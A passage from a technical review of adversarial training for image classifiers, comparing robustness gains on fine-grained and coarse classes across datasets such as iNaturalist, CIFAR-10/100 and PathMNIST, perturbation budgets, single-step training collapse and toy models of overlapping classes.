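which includes only species within height h of the correct one. With h = 2, for example, the attack tries to make the network prefer another species from the same family. A second attack does the reverse and includes only the correct species and those at height h or above. The third represents each group at height h by its highest-scoring species and tries to change the group. With h = 6, it tries to move the prediction into another kingdom.

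Jeanneret and colleagues also developed a curriculum that starts with coarse labels and works towards fine ones:

1. Train the network adversarially to recognise the highest groups in the taxonomy.
2. Move down one level and give each new group a copy of its parent group's weights in the final layer.
3. Train the whole network adversarially on the new labels, and repeat until the labels are species.

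The network trained for 200,000 steps and moved to a new level after 2%, 4%, 6%, 15%, 25% and 35% of them, so it spent the last 65% on species. To save time, the researchers used "free" adversarial training, in which each gradient calculation updates both the altered picture and the network's weights.

The table shows species accuracy for networks trained and tested at three perturbation sizes. Each cell gives the result without the curriculum, then with it.

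| Attack | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4%, 32.8% | 24.9%, 27.2% | 19.7%, 23.3% |
| Ordinary PGD | 12.3%, 13.4% | 7.1%, 8.3% | 4.3%, 6.1% |
| Aimed at species in the same family | 14.4%, 16.0% | 8.8%, 10.5% | 5.5%, 7.5% |
| Aimed at another kingdom | 23.1%, 24.5% | 15.2%, 17.5% | 10.3%, 13.5% |

An attacker can achieve most of its success by targeting nearby species. At 4/255, ordinary PGD fooled the network without the curriculum on 61% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 54% for the attack aimed at the same family and 26% for the attack aimed at another kingdom. At 8/255, the figures were 78%, 72% and 48%. The attack aimed at another kingdom was therefore less than half as successful as ordinary PGD at the smallest perturbation size but more than 60% as successful at the largest.

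The last row counts a picture as wrong if the attack changes the species but not the kingdom, so it doesn't give coarse robust accuracy. But every picture with the right species also has the right kingdom, so at least 23.1% of the pictures kept the right kingdom under the attack aimed at another kingdom at 4/255, compared with 12.3% that kept the right species under ordinary PGD. If that attack is close to the strongest possible, coarse robust accuracy is higher than fine robust accuracy by at least about 11 points at 4/255 and 6 points at 8/255.

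Ordinary PGD caused more mistakes, but again they were no more severe on average than those on unaltered pictures. Without the curriculum at 4/255, the average height of the mistakes was 3.2, roughly the level of an order, whether or not the pictures were attacked. Random wrong labels would average about 5.5, based on the sizes of the groups.

Jeanneret and colleagues didn't report results for a standard network, so the exact robustness gain can't be calculated at either level. But the gain in species accuracy can't exceed the robust accuracy itself, so without the curriculum it was at most 12.3 points at 4/255, 7.1 at 6/255 and 4.3 at 8/255. The fine gain on CIFAR-100 was 21 points at 8/255. The similarity of the species could explain the smaller gain, but so could the species networks' much lower clean accuracy and the small number of training pictures for some species.

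With free adversarial training, the curriculum raised robust accuracy by 1.0 points at 4/255, 1.2 at 6/255 and 1.8 at 8/255. It also reduced the average height of mistakes by 0.14 to 0.22 levels. Part of the improvement came from higher clean accuracy. The share of clean accuracy kept under ordinary PGD rose from 22% to 26% at 8/255, but only from 39% to 41% at 4/255. Under a version of AutoAttack aimed at changing the order, the gains were similar, at 1.1, 1.6 and 2.1 points.

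When Jeanneret and colleagues used TRADES, the improvement from the curriculum didn't grow with perturbation size. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 11.06% to 13.20% at 4/255, from 7.04% to 9.05% at 6/255, and from 4.01% to only 4.47% at 8/255. Clean accuracy at 8/255 rose from 19.9% to 29.8%, so the training settings may have favoured clean accuracy over robustness. Jeanneret and colleagues suspected that they hadn't searched widely enough for the best settings.

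They also tested which part of the curriculum mattered, using free adversarial training at 4/255 with the same settings throughout. Robust accuracy was 11.1% without a curriculum, 11.9% with a curriculum that reinitialized the final layer at each level, and 12.2% when each group inherited its parent's weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the coarse labels first. When the researchers spaced the level changes evenly, which left less time for species, robust accuracy fell to 10.5%, below the result with no curriculum.

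## How do the gains change as the perturbation budget grows?

As the attacker's budget grows on CIFAR-10, the robustness gain starts below zero, climbs steeply to a peak of roughly 70 points and then shrinks. The peak probably comes before 3/255, when the attack fools the standard network on nearly every picture but the adversarially trained one on few. The gain probably peaks at a smaller budget for finer classes, though nobody seems to have measured this directly.

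The training budget limits the size of perturbations during adversarial training, and the test budget limits their size during evaluation. Researchers can raise either budget or both, and each choice gives a different curve of robustness gain against budget.

### A larger test budget

For each picture x, let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes a network misclassify it, with r(x) = 0 if the network is already wrong. Robust accuracy at a test budget ε is the share of pictures with r(x) above ε, so the gain is

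$$G(\epsilon)=P(r_{adv}>\epsilon)-P(r_{std}>\epsilon).$$

At ε = 0, the gain is the difference in clean accuracy, which is usually negative. Most images lie very close to a standard network's decision boundaries, so the first small increases in ε cause many more new errors in the standard network than in the adversarially trained one, and the gain rises sharply. It peaks when the two networks' accuracies are falling at the same rate. After that, the standard network classifies few images correctly, so its accuracy has little room to fall, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy keeps falling and the gain shrinks.

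In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measured most of this curve on CIFAR-10. They trained an 18-layer network with several methods at a budget of 8/255, then attacked it with ten-step PGD at a range of test budgets. ATAS, in the last column, is a single-step training method that adapts its step size.

| Test budget | Standard training | PGD training | TRADES | ATAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
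| 0 | 92.9% | 79.4% | 78.5% | 87.3% |
| 3/255 | – | 70.5% | 69.1% | 74.3% |
| 5/255 | – | 63.1% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 41.9% |
| 9/255 | 0.0% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 36.6% |
| 13/255 | 0.0% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 16.6% |
| 17/255 | 0.0% | 17.0% | 20.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers attacked the standard network at 8/255, and the zeros below that row are inferred from the result, because a larger budget still allows every change that worked at 8/255. With PGD training, the gain is −13.6 points at a test budget of zero, 50.6 points at 8/255 and 17.0 points at 17/255. Only 7 of the 17 points at 17/255 are above chance, and at that budget ATAS does worse than a network that gives the same answer for every picture.

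The table has no figures for the standard network at 3/255 and 5/255, but standard networks tend to lose most of their accuracy at small budgets. In Dong and colleagues' tests, undefended CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 11% at 1/255. If the standard network here loses accuracy about as quickly, the gain at 3/255 is close to 70 points. The gain would peak at a slightly smaller budget, because the adversarially trained network loses about three points for each additional 1/255. The gain therefore seems to peak well below the budget used in training.

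A single network's gain on fine classes can probably exceed its gain on coarse classes only at budgets of a few levels out of 255, because the standard network's accuracy collapses so early as the budget grows.

The test budget can also change which training method looks best. ATAS has the highest robust accuracy in the table at 3/255 and the lowest at 17/255, while TRADES goes from lowest to highest. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, where TRADES beat MMA at test budgets below 12/255 and lost to it at larger ones. Two studies that used different training methods and a single test budget could therefore disagree about fine and coarse classes for reasons unrelated to the classes.

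On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy declines smoothly as the test budget passes the training budget, but Ding and colleagues found that networks trained with PGD on MNIST usually lose their robustness abruptly beyond that point. A network trained with TRADES at a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, failed completely at 0.4.

### A larger training budget

Training at a smaller budget than the attacker's can give more robustness than training at the same budget. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 levels out of 255 and tested all of them at 8. The network trained at 4, half the attacker's budget, was the most robust, and those trained at 1 and 12 did worse.

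Their method differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways. It alters each picture with a single step towards the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability. It also changes the label, giving the correct class between 50% and 90% of the probability instead of all of it, and spreading the rest over the other nine classes.

The table shows how the two main networks performed under increasingly strong versions of PGD at 8/255. The margin loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the incorrect classes.

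| Attack | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, cross-entropy loss | 54.6% | 63.1% | 8.5 points |
| 100 steps, cross-entropy loss | 52.9% | 60.1% | 7.2 points |
| 100 steps, margin loss | 51.9% | 58.0% | 6.1 points |
| 200 steps, margin loss | 51.7% | 57.6% | 5.9 points |

Training at 4 still scores highest in every row, but its lead shrinks as the attack gets stronger. With longer training, the network trained at 4 scored 60.3% under a 200-step attack and 59.3% under a 1,000-step attack, so adding steps had almost stopped helping the attacker. Training at 4 also scored higher on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with 45.7% compared to 40.9% for training at 8 under a 100-step attack using the margin loss.

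These scores probably overstate the method's robustness. AutoAttack appeared two years later, and RobustBench lists a network trained with this method at only about 29% under it, compared with 44% for Mądry and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained network. The listed network has 92.8% clean accuracy, close to the 93% that Wang and Zhang reported for training at 4 and higher than the 91% for training at 8, so it is probably the higher-scoring network or one very like it. Without an AutoAttack score for the network trained at 8, it isn't clear which of the two is more robust.

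The poor result for training at 12 is also hard to interpret, because a multi-step method might have done better at the same budget. Wang and Zhang noticed that single-step training at 12 or 16 produced networks that gave the attack misleading gradients, a known failure of this kind of training.

Ordinary adversarial training seems to work best when the training and attack budgets are about equal. In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, a student report from Brown University, Ahn trained a small nine-layer network on CIFAR-100 at seven budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, using both ten-step PGD and TRADES. Ahn then attacked every network with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

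The standard network's robust accuracy was zero, so the gain equals the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. The gain rose with the training budget up to 8/255, where it reached 22.3 points with PGD and 19.6 with TRADES. Beyond that, the gain from PGD training did not increase significantly, and the gain from TRADES fell. Clean accuracy fell over the whole range. At 8/255 it was 49.6% with PGD training, compared with 69.4% for the standard network.

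The differences between classes also grew with the training budget. The standard deviation of clean accuracy across the 100 classes was 12.7 points for the standard network and 21.6 after PGD training at 8/255. At that budget, robust accuracy ranged from zero for the worst class to 65% for the best. Ahn compared two classes in detail:

- Robust accuracy on chairs improved with the training budget up to 6/255. Even with training at 16/255, it was less than 15 points below clean accuracy.
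- Robust accuracy on foxes never exceeded 5% at any training budget. Under PGD training at the larger budgets, even clean accuracy on foxes fell below 20%.

Under attack, the network trained at 1/255 correctly classified over 80% of its fox training pictures but none of the fox test pictures. It had memorised the training pictures rather than learned features that would protect new ones.

Averaged over the training methods, the seven coarse classes with the lowest robust accuracy were all under 13%, while the other 13 were above 19%. Six of the seven were groups of animals, and the other was the group of people. This fits the idea that classes with many lookalikes gain less, but these classes may just be harder to learn in general, since Ahn found that the classes with low robustness were also hard to learn without any attack.

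Peer-reviewed work supports parts of the report. In an ICML paper, Teymourian and colleagues found a similar drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, from 73.9% to 53.6% after PGD training at 8/255, while accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 27.6%. Tian and colleagues had already found very uneven gains across the ten classes of CIFAR-10. But no peer-reviewed study appears to have repeated the sweep of training budgets on CIFAR-100, so the evidence for the levelling off beyond 8/255 comes from one small network and a fairly weak attack.

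If chairs can tolerate a larger training budget than foxes, a single budget won't suit every picture well. Ding and colleagues gave each picture its own budget. Their method searches for the smallest change that fools the current network, then trains on the picture with a change of about that size, up to a cap. On MNIST, raising the cap from an l2 norm of 2 to 6 increased the average change needed to fool the network from 2.15 to 2.76 but lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 97.7%. Training with PGD at a fixed budget of 4 gave an average of 2.53 and a clean accuracy of 91.8%. The method might suit datasets that mix similar and dissimilar classes, but this experiment used only handwritten digits.

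### Raising both budgets together

The third curve is the most common in papers about training methods, because it shows each network's accuracy against the attack it was trained for. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. They don't state the test budgets for this experiment, but the results fit only if each network was tested at its training budget. For example, the network trained at 4/255 has 66.4% robust accuracy. A network trained at 8/255 with the same method scores 69.1% at a test budget of 3/255 and 61.4% at 5/255, so 66.4% is plausible at a test budget of 4/255 and far too high at 8/255.

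The table gives their results for N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds strong random noise to each image before taking the step. The last column estimates how a network trained at 8/255 would do at each test budget, using linear interpolation between the reported results.

| Training and test budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept | Robust accuracy if trained at 8/255 |
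|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4% | 66.4% | 76% | about 65% |
| 8/255 | 79.1% | 48.7% | 62% | 48.7% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% | 37.5% | 54% | about 32% |
| 16/255 | 61.2% | 29.2% | 48% | about 18% |

Standard training scores zero at budgets of 8/255 and above, so the gain there equals the adversarially trained model's score, which is 48.7 points at 8/255, 37.5 at 12/255 and 29.2 at 16/255. At 4/255, the gain can't exceed 66.4 points. The gain falls more slowly when the training budget matches the test budget, but it still falls.

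The last column shows the effect of matching the training budget to the attack budget. Against a 16/255 attack, training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 raises robust accuracy by about 12 points but lowers clean accuracy by 18. Against a 4/255 attack, training at 4/255 instead of 8/255 barely changes robust accuracy but raises clean accuracy by 8 points. Training with too large a budget therefore mainly reduces clean accuracy, while training with too small a budget reduces robustness.

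These figures have two weaknesses. First, ten-step PGD is a weak attack. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of N-FGSM from 48.7% to 44.0%, and the difference at 12/255 and 16/255 is unknown. Second, N-FGSM adds noise of up to twice the stated budget before the training step, which can bring the total change to a training image to three times that budget.

Other single-step methods did much worse at large budgets. ATAS's robust accuracy fell from 41.9% at 8/255 to 12.1% at 12/255. MultiGrad's was 36.7% at 12/255 and 0.0% at 16/255, where its clean accuracy was still 75%. Zero robust accuracy with good clean accuracy usually means that the training has failed.

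### When single-step training collapses

Mądry and colleagues had already seen single-step training fail at large budgets. In one form of this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network suddenly loses its accuracy under multi-step PGD, often within a single pass through the training data, but remains accurate under FGSM.

Teymourian and colleagues describe the collapse in three stages:

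1. Early in training, the loss rises almost in a straight line, and the network does about equally well against FGSM and PGD.
2. Shortly before the collapse, the decision boundary begins to curl around the original picture and the altered one, and the loss between them starts to bend.
3. The network then misclassifies pictures in the region between the two. FGSM jumps over this region, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds it.

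For example, a network trained with FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under FGSM of 38.2% at a test budget of 3/255 and 91.3% at 5/255, the latter higher than its clean accuracy of about 84%. The network had learned to resist FGSM steps of particular sizes, and its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at both budgets.

An early remedy was to start from a random point within the budget, take the step, and pull the result back inside if it went over. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found that training this way still collapsed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 6/255 on SVHN. They showed that pulling the result back can undo much of the step, leaving a change that resembles random noise. Their method, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and doesn't pull the result back. It stayed robust at large budgets on all three datasets.

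Fine-grained datasets might be more prone to this failure because their decision boundaries lie closer to the images. Teymourian and colleagues trained four networks on three datasets with the random-start version, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD, averaged over several runs. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
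|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 47.2% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SENet-18 | 31.0% | 7.9% | 19.0% |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CIFAR-100 did worse than CIFAR-10 in every row, and the intermediate averages for ResNet-18 and SENet-18 on CIFAR-10 combine successful and failed runs. But Tiny ImageNet, with twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and the same number of training images per class, did better than CIFAR-100 on two networks. SVHN has ten classes and more than 7,000 training images per class on average, yet de Jorge and colleagues saw it collapse at a smaller budget than CIFAR-100. Neither the number of classes nor a shortage of images can explain all of these results.

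The failure can distort a comparison of gains. On PreActResNet-18, random-start training gains 47 points on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. Ten-step PGD training gains 51 and 28 points, so choosing the faster method roughly doubles the apparent difference between the datasets. Nakka and Salzmann's bird networks also had random-start training, but they kept some accuracy under PGD, so they didn't collapse completely.

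Similarity between classes may matter more than their number. Teymourian and colleagues describe PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, as having finer textures and shorter distances between classes than CIFAR-10, and classes of uneven size. At 8/255, N-FGSM had only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, compared with 44.0% on CIFAR-10. Halving the size of the training step raised accuracy under PGD from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10.

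The smaller step seems to correct a weakness of single-step training rather than a limit set by the classes. With ten-step PGD training at the full 8/255, the PathMNIST network reached 54.5% under PGD and 50.7% under AutoAttack, which contradicts the idea that similar classes need a smaller training budget.

Multi-step training can also fail. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on PathMNIST had exactly 18.64% accuracy with and without an attack in every run, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. Ding and colleagues could not train a network on MNIST with PGD at a budget of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, but training succeeded when they varied the budget on a schedule.

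### When there are too few training images

Adversarial training can even produce lower robust accuracy than standard training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proved this for a simple artificial task and reproduced it with photographs. The effect requires a small training set and an attack on the features that identify the class, such as covering part of an object with a black square or blurring a bird in flight.

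The artificial task has n training examples with d features each, where n is smaller than d − 1. The first feature is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, so it identifies the class perfectly. The other features are random noise. The attacker can change only the first feature, and by less than r/2, so the correct class never changes.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Standard training chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. Adversarial training does the same after moving every training example towards the other class by the training budget, here written ε_tr. The resulting weights are proportional to

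$$\left[\,r-2\epsilon_{tr},\; 2\tilde{\gamma}\,\tilde{\theta}\,\right],$$

where the first entry is the weight on the useful feature and the second contains the weights on the noise. The size of the noise weights, set by γ̃, depends on the training examples and not on ε_tr. With r = 12, a training budget of 4.5 reduces the first entry from 12 to 3, so the classifier relies four times less on the only useful feature relative to the noise.

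With few examples and many features, the classifier can separate the training examples almost as well by their random noise, which doesn't help on new examples. The robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r/2-\epsilon_{tr}}{\tilde{\varphi}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ̃ is a positive quantity that also depends on the training examples. The error rises steadily with ε_tr. Adversarial training does make the classifier's answers harder to change, but it adds so many errors on unaltered examples that robust accuracy still falls.

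Clarysse and colleagues cut birds out of CUB-200 photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained models to tell water birds from land birds. When the attacker could brighten or darken the bird, adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than about 200 training pictures and raised it with more. When the attacker could add motion blur, it lowered robust accuracy with 20 pictures and raised it with 50. The same reversal occurred on subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could cover a 2 × 2 square of pixels.

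Fine-grained datasets look vulnerable to this at first. Adversarial training began to help against changes in lighting at 100 training images per class, and CUB-200 has far fewer per species. CUB-200 also fits the theorem's condition, since a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, many more than the dataset has training images. CIFAR-10, by contrast, has more training images than colour values per image.

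However, the theorem covers linear classifiers, and networks that classify birds usually start from features learned on ImageNet. More importantly, Clarysse and colleagues demonstrated the effect only for visible attacks aimed at the object. They accept that adversarial training works well against small changes bounded by an l-infinity or l2 norm. Nakka and Salzmann's results on birds are consistent with this, since adversarial training still added about six points to the robust accuracy of their attention branch. The danger for fine-grained datasets is more likely to come from attacks such as stickers, shadows and blur.

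The water-bird experiment can't show whether granularity itself matters, because the task had only two broad classes. A better test would compare similar and dissimilar species, using the same number of pictures per class and the same lighting attack.

### Do finer classes reach their peak sooner?

The gain peaks at about the point where the standard network has lost nearly all its accuracy, because the adversarially trained network declines much more slowly. Anything that makes the standard network lose accuracy sooner should therefore move the peak to a smaller budget. In Cui and colleagues' bird experiment, the perturbation needed to fool a standard network was 44% as large for similar species as for dissimilar ones. If similarity reduced the perturbation needed for every image by that ratio in both networks, the peak for similar species would be just as high but come at 44% of the budget.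 In practice it would probably also be lower, since networks have lower clean accuracy on similar species.

That calculation is only a rough guide, because Cui and colleagues didn't train any of their bird networks adversarially. It also concerns very small budgets. On CIFAR-10 the peak seems to lie below 3/255, so tests at 4/255 or 8/255 will usually fall beyond the peak for both fine and coarse classes. Those tests can still measure how quickly the gain shrinks after the peak.

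The gain seems to shrink faster for some fine-grained classes. As the training and test budgets rose together from 4/255 to 8/255, robust accuracy fell by 65% on iNaturalist-H species and by 27% on CIFAR-10 with N-FGSM. But the two experiments used different training methods and image sizes, and some species had very few training images.

The effect nearly disappears in a comparison within *SORA*, which avoids most of these differences. With an l2 budget of 0.5, Teymourian and colleagues' method had 53.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 30.2% on CIFAR-100, using the same 18-layer design. With the harsher l-infinity budget of 8/255, it had 48.6% and 26.1%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was therefore 56% of that on CIFAR-10 under the milder attack and 54% under the harsher one. This slight drop is in the expected direction, but the attacks differ in kind as well as in strength.

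A dataset with closer classes doesn't always gain less at a budget of 8/255. PathMNIST's classes are closer together than CIFAR-10's, but ten-step PGD training at that budget produced a gain of 50.2 points under AutoAttack on PathMNIST and 46.2 on CIFAR-10.

Finding the peaks would require scoring a standard and an adversarially trained network on both fine and coarse labels at several test budgets below 3/255. De Jorge and colleagues varied the budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they trained and tested each network at the same budget and compared adversarial training methods with one another, so their curves can't show where the gain over standard training is largest.

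## Why would similar classes limit what adversarial training can gain?

Much of the limit seems to come from what networks can learn from a finite number of pictures. In standard datasets, pictures of different classes are much further apart than the usual perturbation budgets, so a classifier could in principle resist every permitted change. The simplest explanation, that similar classes lie closer together and so an attacker needs a smaller change to turn one into the other, works exactly in a toy model with two overlapping classes.

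### Two overlapping classes

Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each forms a round cloud of points with a normal distribution. The centres are a distance 2D apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of s in every direction. The best boundary is flat and lies halfway between the centres. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε moves each point straight towards it, so the classifier stays right only about points that start more than ε inside the correct side. Its robust accuracy is

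$$\Phi\left(\frac{D-\epsilon}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Budget | Dissimilar classes (D = 3s) | Similar classes (D = 1.5s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| 0.5s | 99.4% | 84.1% |
| s | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 1.5s | 93.3% | 50.0% |
| 2s | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| 3s | 50.0% | 6.7% |

A perturbation budget of s lowers accuracy by about 2 points for the dissimilar classes and about 24 for the similar ones. Once ε exceeds D, a classifier that always gives the same answer does better, because it is right half the time.

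A more complicated classifier wouldn't help, because linear classifiers are optimal for data of this kind, as Bhagoji (2019) showed in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a proof for l-infinity attacks, which can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived optimal robust classifiers for both two and three classes.

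But these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, not gains from adversarial training. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that when both clouds have the same spread, standard and adversarial training lead to the same boundary. Adversarial training then doesn't improve robust accuracy, however similar the classes are.

Adversarial training can improve robustness once the data also contain a feature that is reliable but fragile. As an invented example, add a second feature on which the class centres are only 0.6s apart but the spread is 0.1s. The classifier with the fewest clean errors gives this feature 10 times the weight of the first for the dissimilar classes (D = 3s) and 20 times for the similar ones (D = 1.5s). Its clean accuracy is above 99.9% in both cases, but at a perturbation budget of s its robust accuracy is 0.2% for the dissimilar classes and practically zero for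 the similar ones. A classifier that ignored the fragile feature would have robust accuracies of 97.7% and 69.1%, so adversarial training could gain about 97.5 points on the dissimilar classes and 69 on the similar ones.

### How far apart real pictures are

Two normal distributions always overlap a little because they have no edges, but classes of photographs may not overlap at all. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each picture to the nearest picture of a different class. The table gives the usual perturbation budget and the smallest such distance for each dataset, in pixel levels out of 255. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the ImageNet classes.

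| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

An attacker could move two pictures from different classes towards each other, so the distance between them has to exceed twice the perturbation budget to keep them distinct. It does on all four datasets, apart from a handful of duplicate and very noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10, the closest such pair differs by 54 levels out of 255 in at least one colour value, and changing both pictures by 8 levels can close only 16 of those.

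Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. It picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the picture. An unchanged picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

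A related test suggests that even cats and dogs, which attacks on CIFAR-10 often confuse, can be told apart under attack. If an attacker can turn two pictures of different classes into the same picture, no classifier can be right about both, so counting how many such pairs can be formed gives a lower bound on the error. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives bounds of this kind for cats and dogs, and Yang and colleagues describe the results of such work as zero for typical perturbation sizes. The bound covers only the pictures in the dataset, so the true limit for all possible cats and dogs could be higher.

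Class separation alone therefore can't explain why CIFAR-10 networks lose so much accuracy at 8/255. It may matter more for finer classes, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure any fine-grained dataset. Doing so would probably reveal little, because the l-infinity distance depends only on the single colour value that differs most. Two photographs of the same bird in different poses would also be far apart, so a large distance between two species may only reflect differences between individual photographs.

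### Why a robust classifier can be hard to learn

Constructing the perfect classifier in the proof requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, but a real network is trained on only a sample. A new picture of an oak may be closer to a training picture of a maple than to any training picture of an oak.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the main difficulty is learning to separate attacked pictures in a way that carries over to new ones. After adversarial training, Yang and colleagues' network correctly classified about 93% of its training pictures under ten-step PGD at 8/255, but only 43.5% of the test pictures. On Restricted ImageNet, with a much smaller perturbation budget, the gap between training and test accuracy was only 8 points.

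They identified two requirements besides separation. The network's outputs must change slowly around each picture, and this smoothness must extend to pictures outside the training set. Adversarial training helped with the first, reducing a measure of the outputs' rate of change from 426 to 26 on CIFAR-10. To improve the second, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Adding dropout to TRADES raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN.

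*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) formalizes the difference between a robust classifier existing and being learnable in its "No Free Robustness" theorem, which concerns a family of artificial tasks. For every task in the family, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. The linear classifier needs only the sign of one coordinate. The other coordinates place each example at a corner of a hypercube, and an arbitrary rule can also determine the label from that corner. If an attacker can reverse the easy coordinate, a robust classifier has to use the arbitrary rule, which it can learn only from examples at the corners, and a 30-dimensional hypercube has more than a billion of them.

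Similar classes could raise the same problem to a lesser degree, even though real classes aren't arbitrary in this way. Two sparrow species may differ in a faint stripe that an attacker can erase and in a combination of shape and proportion that an attacker can't. Learning the combination probably takes more pictures than learning the stripe, and CUB-200 has very few of each species.

### Do finer classes need a smaller training budget?

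Adversarial training might also remove the features that separate similar classes. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, illustrated this with a task in which one pixel is 0 for one class and δ for the other, and every other pixel is 0. A standard network can separate the classes however small δ is. But if δ is smaller than ε, a network trained to ignore changes of size ε can't be expected to separate them. They therefore proposed that finer datasets need a smaller ε in training.

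The idea came from experiments on transfer, which means reusing a network trained on one dataset for another. Networks were trained on ImageNet at a range of l2 budgets, their internal features were kept fixed, and a linear classifier was fitted to those features for each of 12 other datasets. The best training budget was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100. For the other ten datasets, which included birds, cars and aircraft, it tended to be about ten times smaller.

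Resolution could explain much of this. Enlarging a CIFAR image to ImageNet size turns each original pixel into a block of pixels, which increases the l2 distance between classes. To test this explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with the training budget in almost the same way on every dataset as it did on the two CIFAR datasets.

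They presented this as support for their hypothesis, though not as conclusive evidence. It supports the idea that small details require a small budget, since shrinking a picture destroys such details. It is weaker evidence about class granularity, because the fine-grained datasets no longer needed a much smaller budget after shrinking, even though their labels were just as fine. The difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is more relevant to granularity, because both have the same resolution.

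All these results are for clean accuracy after transfer. For example, adversarially trained features raised it from 81.3% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.1% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100. The resulting classifiers were not tested against attacks, so the experiment doesn't show which training budget makes a fine-grained classifier most robust. Unlike the transfer results, the limited evidence on robustness favors a larger budget, since PGD training worked well at the full 8/255 on both CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST.

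### Giving the same class closer neighbours

Lee and colleagues varied how similar the other classes were to cats. They used TRADES to train two networks, each on five CIFAR-10 classes. One learned to distinguish cats from dogs, horses, deer and birds, and the other learned to distinguish the same cat pictures from planes, ships, trucks and cars. Under a strong attack, cats had the lowest accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second.

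This is some of the clearest evidence that similarity itself limits robustness, because the two tasks had the same number of classes, resolution and number of pictures per class. If standard training leaves no robust accuracy on either task, as on the full CIFAR-10, the difference in robust accuracy equals the difference in gain. The results appear only in charts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

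A second experiment used two-class networks, each trained to distinguish birds from one other class. The other classes were deer, horses and trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. Accuracy on birds rose with distance, both for standard networks on clean pictures and for adversarially trained networks under PGD at 8/255. Distance was measured between the median features of each class inside an adversarially trained network, so this result is partly circular, because classes that a network confuses will tend to have similar features in that network.

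Their theory uses two normally distributed classes with different spreads. Every feature has mean η and standard deviation σ > 1 in the harder class, and mean −αη and standard deviation 1 in the easier one. The errors of the best linear classifier depend on the distance and the budget only through

$$g=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\eta-\epsilon,$$

which is half the distance between the means minus the budget. For the best classifier, a larger budget therefore has the same effect as moving the classes closer together. As g shrinks, the harder class's error rises, and so does the difference between the two classes' errors.

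The table shows this calculation for a single feature with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Each cell gives the error on the harder class, then on the easier one.

| Distance between the means | No attack | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
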